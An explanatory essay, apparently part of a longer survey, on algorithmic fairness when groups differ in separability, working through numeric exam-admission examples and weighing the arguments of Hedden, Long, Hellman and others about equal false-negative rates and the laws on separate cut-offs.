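Higher Chernoff information doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. Suppose a college has a yes-or-no signal that is right 80% of the time and adds an independent one that is right 60% of the time. Chernoff information rises from 0.22 to 0.24. But with equal base rates, the most accurate rule is still to follow the first signal whenever the two disagree, so accuracy stays at 80% and the FNR at 20%.

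The weak signal can still reduce the accuracy lost under equal opportunity. If the college has to reduce this group's FNR to 8% to match another group, it must accept some people whose first signal is unfavourable. Accuracy is 62% if it chooses them by lottery and 70% if it chooses those with a favourable second signal.

### A second measure in the exam example

In the exam example, Dutta and colleagues add a second score for the less separable group. It averages 1 for negatives and 2 for positives. Within each label, it has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the exam score. The squared distance between the positive and negative averages rises from 9 to 10, so Chernoff information rises from 9/8 to 10/8.

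| Less separable group | Exam only | With the second score |
|---|---|---|
| Chernoff information | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Best accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| FNR at best accuracy | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy with an FNR of 2.3% | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| FPR with an FNR of 2.3% | 15.9% | 12.3% |

In the last two rows, the college keeps the more separable group's cut-off fixed and matches that group's FNR in the other group. The second score prevents about 180 wrong admissions among 5,000 negatives. If both cut-offs can move, equal opportunity adds about 60 errors among 20,000 applicants with the second score, compared with 87 without it. The college would need seven independent scores of this quality to make the groups equally separable and remove the loss entirely.

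Giving a new measure to everyone can widen the gap between the groups, even if it helps both. Suppose that in the less separable group an interview score is as useful as the second score, but in the more separable group it puts positives and negatives 3 standard deviations apart. The distance in the more separable group then rises from 4 to 5 standard deviations.

| | Exam only | With the interview |
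|---|---|---|
| Group-optimal FNR, more separable group | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| Group-optimal FNR, less separable group | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| FNR gap | 4.4 points | 5.1 points |
| Errors, no fairness constraint | 896 | 631 |
| Errors, equal opportunity | 983 | 796 |

Equal opportunity now adds about 164 errors instead of 87, but the fair rule makes fewer errors than it did before, and its shared FNR falls from 4.6% to 3.6%. A college that judged the interview only by the FNR gap, or by the loss of accuracy from equal opportunity, would reject it even though it improves decisions for both groups.

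### Collecting more about some applicants

Another option is to gather extra information where it is most useful. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) studies a decision-maker who can collect only a limited number of features per person on average. One method sets a different number for each group. The other keeps collecting features about a person until the estimated chance of a positive label is high or low enough to decide, more features stop helping, or none are left.

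They tested these methods on data about Mexican household poverty, American incomes, German credit and heart disease, and compared them with earlier methods that equalise error rates by making some decisions at random. On the poverty and income data, they required both equal opportunity and calibration, meaning that, for example, about 30% of people given a 30% chance of being positive are positive. With the same average number of features, varying the number by group gave both groups substantially lower error rates than randomisation did. For equalised odds, varying the number by person usually worked best. Group budgets could not achieve equalised odds on the income data because no pair of budgets and cut-offs matched both error rates across the groups.

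The advantage depends on information being scarce. With a limited budget, Noriega-Campero and colleagues can move a question from someone whose case is clear to someone whose case is doubtful. If every feature were free, ignoring some of them for the group that is easier to classify would only discard information, and the best fair rule using all the features would be at least as accurate.

Equalising error rates may also be the wrong aim for this spending. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (2019) criticises this aim and instead requires the decision-maker to give each group a minimum total benefit. Screening and benefits share a budget, so every extra check leaves less money to distribute.

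Extra questions can also burden applicants. Dutta and colleagues respond that job and loan applicants are seeking an opportunity and often want to provide more evidence, just as a patient in pain would rather have more tests than be sent home. This argument is convincing for an optional interview, but less so if refusing to hand over bank records means losing the loan. They add that an institution can always collect the feature from everyone. That spreads the burden equally but, as the interview example shows, may widen the FNR gap. Noriega-Campero and colleagues treat all features as equally costly and leave what applicants give up in money, opportunity and privacy to future work.

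### Adding noise

Organisations sometimes do the reverse and deliberately make their data worse to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one person's record has only a limited effect on the results. Nichani and colleagues study how the Chernoff difference changes when an organisation adds normally distributed noise to every feature.

Suppose each group's scores are normal with equal spread for positives and negatives. Let p be the distance between the averages in one group and σ² the variance, and let q and τ² be the same quantities in the other group, with p at least as large as q. Noise with variance η² changes the Chernoff difference to

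|p² / [8(σ² + η²)] − q² / [8(τ² + η²)]|

Noise removes a larger fraction of the Chernoff information from the group whose scores originally had less variance. Nichani and colleagues prove that there are three possible patterns as the noise increases:

1. If τ²/σ² is between q²/p² and q/p, the difference grows to a maximum and then shrinks. The group with the closer averages starts out less separable and is also more sensitive to noise.
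2. If τ²/σ² is below q²/p², that group starts out more separable but loses its advantage. The difference falls to zero, grows again to a maximum and then shrinks.
3. Otherwise, the difference never increases.

The table gives an example of each pattern, using the paper's parameters. The FNRs are for the group-optimal classifiers at equal base rates.

| Pattern | Noise variance | Chernoff difference | FNRs of the two groups | FNR gap |
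|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.26 | 0.03% and 0.13% | 0.1 points |
| 1 | 1.1 | 3.89 | 0.1% and 8.2% | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 0 | 11.1 | 18.0% and almost 0% | 18.0 points |
| 2 | 2.04 | 0 | 20.4% and 20.4% | 0 points |
| 3 | 0 | 4.89 | 0.06% and 20.2% | 20.2 points |
| 3 | 1 | 2.10 | 1.8% and 33.4% | 31.6 points |

Nichani and colleagues say that privacy can help fairness in the third pattern. Yet in this example the FNR gap grows by more than 11 points while the Chernoff difference falls by more than half. The noise multiplies the smaller FNR by about 30, which brings the ratio of the two rates closer to 1, but it adds more percentage points to the larger FNR. A falling Chernoff difference therefore does not by itself show that noise has made the groups more equal.

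This effect may be small in real data. Using their neural estimator, Nichani and colleagues found that noise barely changed the difference in separability between groups in the Adult data. In a survey of American high-school students, the difference between ethnic groups was larger and rose slightly with noise, and the trade-off between fairness and accuracy became very slightly steeper. However, they measured fairness in that test by the gap in false positive rates, so the result is not direct evidence about equal opportunity.

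The variance alone also doesn't determine how much privacy people get. For records scaled to a length of at most 1, the basic guarantee in the paper requires a noise variance of 8 log(1.25/δ)/ε², where ε limits the effect of one record and δ allows for rare exceptions. With ε just below 1 and δ at one in 100,000, the variance must be about 94, which would obscure almost any feature. Tighter guarantees for particular training methods need much less noise.

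### Is fairness free?

In the second pattern, Nichani and colleagues found that noise sometimes improved fairness at the same accuracy, which they call "free fairness". In their example, the averages for positives and negatives are 5.5 points apart in one group, with a standard deviation of 3. In the other group, they are 2.4 points apart with a standard deviation of 0.25, which makes that group almost perfectly separable.

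The difference disappears when the two values of Chernoff information are equal:

η² = (q²σ² − p²τ²) / (p² − q²) = (5.76 × 9 − 30.25 × 0.0625) / (30.25 − 5.76) ≈ 2.04

At that point, both groups have an FNR of 20.4%, up from 18.0% in one group and almost zero in the other. The noise has equalized the rates by making both groups worse off. If the groups are the same size, overall accuracy falls from 91.0% to 79.6%.

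It looks free only because of what Nichani and colleagues compared it with. To draw their curves, they varied the classifier for the less separable group and kept the other group's classifier at its optimum. On clean data, closing the gap this way means reducing the less separable group's FNR to almost zero, so the classifier has to accept nearly everyone in that group. Moving both cut-offs works much better:

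| Way of closing the FNR gap | FNR in both groups | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, moving one group's cut-off | Almost 0% | 75.0% |
| Noise with variance 2.04 | 20.4% | 79.6% |
| Clean data, moving both cut-offs | 9.8% | 87.7% |

The last option is more accurate than the noisy one for each group, at 80.4% for the less separable group and 95.1% for the other. The noisy classifier also satisfies equalised odds, but a classifier using clean data could do so more accurately. Giving both groups the less separable group's original error rates would result in an accuracy of 82.0%.

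Adding noise to the features can never improve the best attainable trade-off. Any classifier that uses noised features can be reproduced from the clean features by adding the same noise and then applying the classifier. This leaves each applicant's chance of acceptance and each group's FNR and FPR unchanged. A classifier on noised features is therefore a randomised classifier on the clean ones, so the best fair rule for the clean features must be at least as accurate as any fair rule for the noised ones. If the organisation adds noise only to the training data, the resulting model already uses clean features when it classifies applicants, so the same limit applies.

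Noise can still help if the choice of models is restricted, for example when only one group's cut-off is allowed to move. It might also reduce variance by keeping a model from overfitting a small training sample. An organisation that does not need the noise for privacy could instead move both cut-offs in the first case and collect more records in the second.

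## Whether a false-negative gap is unfair when groups differ in separability

Organisations that can't get better features have to decide whether to equalise false-negative rates with the data they have. In the exam example, the most accurate cut-offs wrongly reject 2.3% of deserving applicants in the more separable group and 6.7% in the less separable one. Whether the college should give up some accuracy to close this gap depends partly on whether the gap is unfair in itself.

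### One standard, different error rates

The main argument against equalising has three steps:

1. A decision-maker treats two groups alike by holding everyone to the same standard of risk.
2. A group's error rates depend on that standard and on how risk is distributed among the group's members.
3. Two groups with different distributions of risk will therefore usually have different error rates under the same standard.

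If this is right, removing the gap means holding the groups to different standards. Economists call the underlying problem infra-marginality. The margin is the point where a decision could go either way, and error rates also count people far from it.

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes a hypothetical in which white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search everyone with more than a 10% chance of carrying it, they will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers. The officers apply the same standard to both groups, even though the lower success rate could suggest that they search Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

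Differences in separability can even make the group treated more leniently look like the one discriminated against. In another of their examples, officers search "red" drivers whose chance of carrying contraband is above 30% and "blue" drivers whose chance is above 25%, so the blue group faces the harsher rule. But guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group. Officers therefore search a smaller share of blue drivers (64%, compared with 71% of red drivers) and find contraband more often when they do (44% of searches, compared with 39%). Both comparisons wrongly suggest discrimination against the red group.

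Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that formal fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. They estimate that if doctors screened everyone with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, they would screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it. To equalise these rates, the doctors would have to skip some Asian patients above the threshold or screen some white patients below it, which would harm those patients.

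A single standard of risk is less reassuring when the evidence about one group is poor. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in an earlier version of the same paper, describe a bank that judges applicants only by neighbourhood, ignoring income and credit history. The bank could refuse nearly all minority applicants while applying one standard to everyone. They argue that this bank is discriminating, because it gives up profit by refusing good applicants it could have identified.

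This reply works if the bank already has the information. But the bank may never have collected it, perhaps because the group was too small to justify the expense. It would then apply one standard to everyone, make as much profit as its records allow and still refuse many good applicants from that group. The first step of the argument is therefore incomplete, because people can also fairly complain about the quality of the evidence used to judge them.

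### Coins and rooms

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a gap can exist without any unfairness. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and enters one of two rooms at random. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the label is above 50%. The table's figures hold if the coins land heads exactly in proportion to their labels.

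| Room | People | Chance of heads | Prediction | Land heads | Land tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 75% | Heads | 9 | 3 |
| A | 8 | 12.5% | Tails | 1 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 60% | Heads | 6 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 40% | Tails | 4 | 6 |

If heads is the positive label, the false-negative rate (FNR) is 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Half the people in each room are positives, so the gap comes entirely from separability. Yet the algorithm doesn't use room membership, only the best possible evidence about each person. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, so equal FNRs can't be a necessary condition for fairness.

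Satisfying equal opportunity would lead to strange predictions here. The way that adds the fewest expected errors is to predict heads for three-quarters of the people in room B whose coins have only a 40% chance of heads. This raises the expected number of errors among the 40 people from 12 to 13.5.

One objection is that race and sex, unlike rooms, have a history of oppression behind them and influence people's features. Hedden agrees, but replies that a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a criterion is necessary for fairness. He adds that the same gap could arise if we assigned real loan applicants to rooms at random. *People are not coins*, a reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that criteria like equal FNRs might be necessary for some of them.

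In Hedden's example, a coin's label contains everything anyone could know before the toss, so nobody in room B has been measured badly. An exam score leaves out things that the college could find out. The example shows that a false-negative gap can arise without unfairness, but not that the gap is fair when one group's features are less informative than they need to be. Hedden also accepts that a gap can be evidence of unfairness.

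Calibration within each group is the only one of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers that passes his test. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Hu (2025) argues that unless a score is perfectly accurate, calibrating it for some groups, such as men and women, will leave it miscalibrated for some other group those people belong to. If so, calibration can't guarantee that a score means the same thing whatever groups a person belongs to.

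### Who has a complaint?

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that a higher error rate does not by itself give anyone grounds for complaint. Suppose a teacher grades 30 papers from each of two class sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. Whenever the teacher gives a B, there is a 20% chance that the paper deserved an A.

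The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 in section 2, of which 4 are wrong. So 10% of the students who deserve an A in section 1 get a B, compared with 40% in section 2. (Long calls these mistakes false positives because the teacher is looking for B papers. They correspond to false negatives here, because an A is the better result.) The argument then runs as follows:

1. The higher rate gives students in section 2 no reason to wish they had been in section 1, since a B is equally likely to be wrong in both.
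2. If they have no such reason, they have no complaint of unfair procedure based on the rate.
3. If nobody has such a complaint, the difference in rates is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The first premise is plausible here because the gap comes from base rates, but it is false in the exam example. An applicant who scores 2.3 and would pass is rejected in the less separable group, where the cut-off is 2.5, but would be accepted in the other group, where the cut-off is 2. Rejections are also wrong more often in the less separable group, where 6.7% of rejected applicants would have passed, compared with 2.3% in the other. A deserving applicant in the less separable group therefore has a clear reason to wish to be in the other one.

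Long could reply that the college made the right decision on its evidence, because a score of 2.3 means a much lower chance of passing in the less separable group. But the chance is lower only because people who fail score higher in that group, so the applicant loses a place because of how other members of the group performed.

Grant (2023), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls a similar problem "evidentiary unfairness". Poor people who would repay a loan may be unable to show it, because they share features, such as neighbourhood, with people who would default.

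Long allows for this kind of complaint, since a calibrated procedure can still expose people to more risk of error than necessary. But the natural remedy is a more accurate procedure, and lowering the cut-off for the less separable group makes decisions about that group less accurate.

Long's second argument is that equalising error rates can hurt a disadvantaged group. Suppose officials gave cash payments to defendants with high COMPAS risk scores. Among defendants who were later rearrested, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had low scores. Equal opportunity would therefore require officials to make payments easier to get for white defendants or harder for Black defendants. If a gap were always a reason to adjust the cut-offs, officials would have a reason to adjust them here.

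Long accepts separate cut-offs when mistakes harm one group more than another. In the exam example, a common cut-off of 2.32 satisfies equal opportunity with the fewest errors. By using it, the college acts as if a wrong admission were 3.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection in the more separable group, but only 0.58 times as bad in the other. Harm alone would justify this only if a wrong rejection, relative to a wrong admission, were about six times as harmful in the less separable group as in the more separable one.

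### The case for equal rates

Supporters of equal opportunity start from what applicants deserve. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that a decision rule is unfair if it gives different statistical prospects to people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes. If the ability to pass the course justifies admission, then everyone who would pass should have the same chance of getting in, whichever group they belong to, as equal opportunity requires.

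The disagreement is about what justifies admission. If the justification is evidence that an applicant would pass, then applicants with equally strong evidence should have equal prospects, so the same principle supports a single standard of risk.

Long offers an explanation of why equal rates seem fair. Suppose 50 men and 100 women are known to be short enough for a caving trip, but there is room for only 120 people. The fair procedure is a lottery in which everyone has a 20% chance of missing out. (The paper gives 25%, but 30 out of 150 is 20%.) The organisers can give everyone the same chance because they know who qualifies. A college doesn't know which applicants are qualified, so it can equalise the chances only by accepting weaker evidence from one group than from the other.

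This explains why equal rates are not automatically fair under uncertainty, but not who should bear the burden of that uncertainty. Hardt and colleagues would place it on the decision-maker, who can improve the predictions. Their argument for equal opportunity is stronger when groups differ in separability than when they differ only in base rates, because poor evidence causes the problem in the first case.

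Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to relying on equal predictive accuracy because it concerns what we should believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns what we should do. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. A difference suggests that something may be wrong, such as biased data, but doesn't prove it. Babic and Johnson King (2025) also treat a difference in this ratio as initial evidence of unfairness, because it may mean that the decision-maker does not care equally about both groups.

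In the exam example, this test favours the most accurate cut-offs, which produce one false positive for every false negative in both groups. A common cut-off of 2.32 produces about 0.2 false positives per false negative in the more separable group and 2 in the less separable group. Equal opportunity therefore creates the kind of difference that Hellman would investigate.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone (2023) consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. No cut-off can raise accuracy for the less separable exam group above 93.3%, so on this view the college should look for better features.

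### Does equal opportunity encourage better data?

Hardt and colleagues claim that equal opportunity gives organisations a reason to collect better data, and the earlier example supports this. In that example, the college collects a second score only for the less separable group. Among 20,000 applicants, the score would prevent about 99 errors without a fairness requirement and about 127 under the most accurate form of equal opportunity. It would prevent about 180 if the college also had to leave the more separable group's cut-off at 2, which is the remedy that admits the most people who fail.

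The incentive disappears if those errors do the college little harm. A college that collects fees from students who fail may not mind admitting them. But failing harms the students, just as defaulting harms borrowers. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that borrowers who default face fees, penalties and damage to their future credit, and that foreclosures can lower the value of neighbouring homes. Part of the burden that equal opportunity is meant to shift to the lender can therefore fall on the group the rule is meant to help.

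Lowering the less separable group's cut-off from 2.5 to 2 admits 220 more people who would pass and 459 more who would fail. The group as a whole benefits only if the harm to a student of failing is less than about 48% of the benefit of passing. For a cut-off of 2.32, the limit is about 76%. Failing a short course with no fees might do little enough harm to meet either condition, but failing an expensive degree might do too much.

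The same question comes up in criminal justice, where Corbett-Davies and Goel consider equal FPRs. They suppose the best rule in Broward County, Florida, is to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. Equalising FPRs would change the threshold to about 31% for Black and 17% for white defendants. (The paper has these figures reversed, which contradicts its own explanation.) Some low-risk white defendants would go to jail, while some higher-risk Black defendants would go free and might harm people in their own communities.

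They also question whether unequal error rates are a sign of poor information. In the Broward County data, predictions were slightly better for Black defendants than for white defendants, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 and 0.75, yet Black defendants had a much higher FPR. When the researchers made the predictions for Black defendants worse and kept the threshold fixed, the FPRs became equal only once the area had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance.

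An organisation that wants accurate decisions has no reason to do this, but it might if a regulator judges it only by the false-negative gap. A regulator that wants better data would do better to look at each group's accuracy too.

### Levelling down and the worst-off group

With a common cut-off of 2.5, the college rejects an additional 220 deserving applicants from the more separable group, and nobody in the other group benefits. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to this kind of levelling down. They say that many fairness measures lead to it because those measures consider only how performance is distributed between groups, and that researchers don't do the measurement and analysis needed to justify it. They propose starting from the harms that people suffer.

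An egalitarian could answer that equality has some value even when it helps nobody. But the college would still have to explain to 220 deserving people why that value matters more than admitting them.

The objection is weaker when places are limited. Suppose the college must fill exactly 10,000 places. Its most accurate cut-offs would admit 5,000 applicants from each group. It could satisfy equal opportunity and still fill 10,000 places by using a common cut-off of about 2.35, which would move about 200 places to the less separable group. The college would then reject 132 additional deserving applicants from the more separable group and 88 fewer from the less separable one. Accuracy still falls, but some deserving applicants gain.

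Another approach is to make the worst-served group's error as small as possible. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) take this approach and also exclude any classifier if another would lower one group's error without raising any other group's. They look for weights on the groups' errors such that minimizing the weighted total also minimizes the worst-served group's error.

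In the exam example, the less separable group's error rate is at least 6.7% at any cut-off. A common cut-off of 2.5 reaches this minimum, but so do the group-optimal cut-offs, which also give the more separable group a lower error rate. Under the rule against waste, the college would therefore use the group-optimal cut-offs, leaving the FNR gap unchanged. If the college must use one cut-off for everyone, 2.5 minimises the worst error rate, because any other cut-off would raise the less separable group's error rate.

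The table compares these recommendations, with the more separable group first. Each group has 5,000 positives and 5,000 negatives.

| Aim | Cut-offs | Positives rejected | Negatives admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same standard of risk | 2 and 2.5 | 114 and 334 | 114 and 334 |
| Lowest worst-group error, separate cut-offs | 2 and 2.5 | 114 and 334 | 114 and 334 |
| Lowest worst-group error, one cut-off | 2.5 for both | 334 and 334 | 31 and 334 |
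| Equal FNRs, fewest errors | 2.32 for both | 232 and 232 | 51 and 467 |
| Equal FNRs, more separable group protected | 2 for both | 114 and 114 | 114 and 793 |

The worst-group approach works here because it counts both kinds of error. A college that minimised only the highest FNR would admit everyone.

None of these aims accounts for how much each mistake harms the applicant. Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions change people's welfare.

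Suppose that, in both groups, failing harms a student half as much as passing helps. A college that cared only about its applicants' welfare would then admit everyone with more than a one-in-three chance of passing. The FNRs would fall to 1.5% and 4.2%, so deserving applicants in both groups would do better, but a gap would remain. Giving everyone's welfare equal weight therefore does not by itself equalize FNRs.

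### Whether the law allows separate cut-offs

Separate cut-offs may be illegal even when an organisation considers them fair. In the United States, as Corbett-Davies and colleagues note, the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *SFFA v. Harvard* bars colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, which rules out separate exam cut-offs by race. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on these grounds in any aspect of a credit transaction, so a lender with separate cut-offs by race or sex would face serious legal risk. Courts have sometimes been more willing to allow the use of group membership to improve a prediction. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court approved a risk assessment that took sex into account.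 Hellman argued in 2020 that using race within an algorithm does not always count as disparate treatment.

The European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits treating people less favourably because of their racial or ethnic origin, in areas including employment and education. Article 5 lets member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to race, but it does not mention separate cut-offs, so an organisation that used them would need to show that they fell under such a measure. The EU's AI Act allows some use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but this permission does not exempt the resulting decisions from discrimination law.
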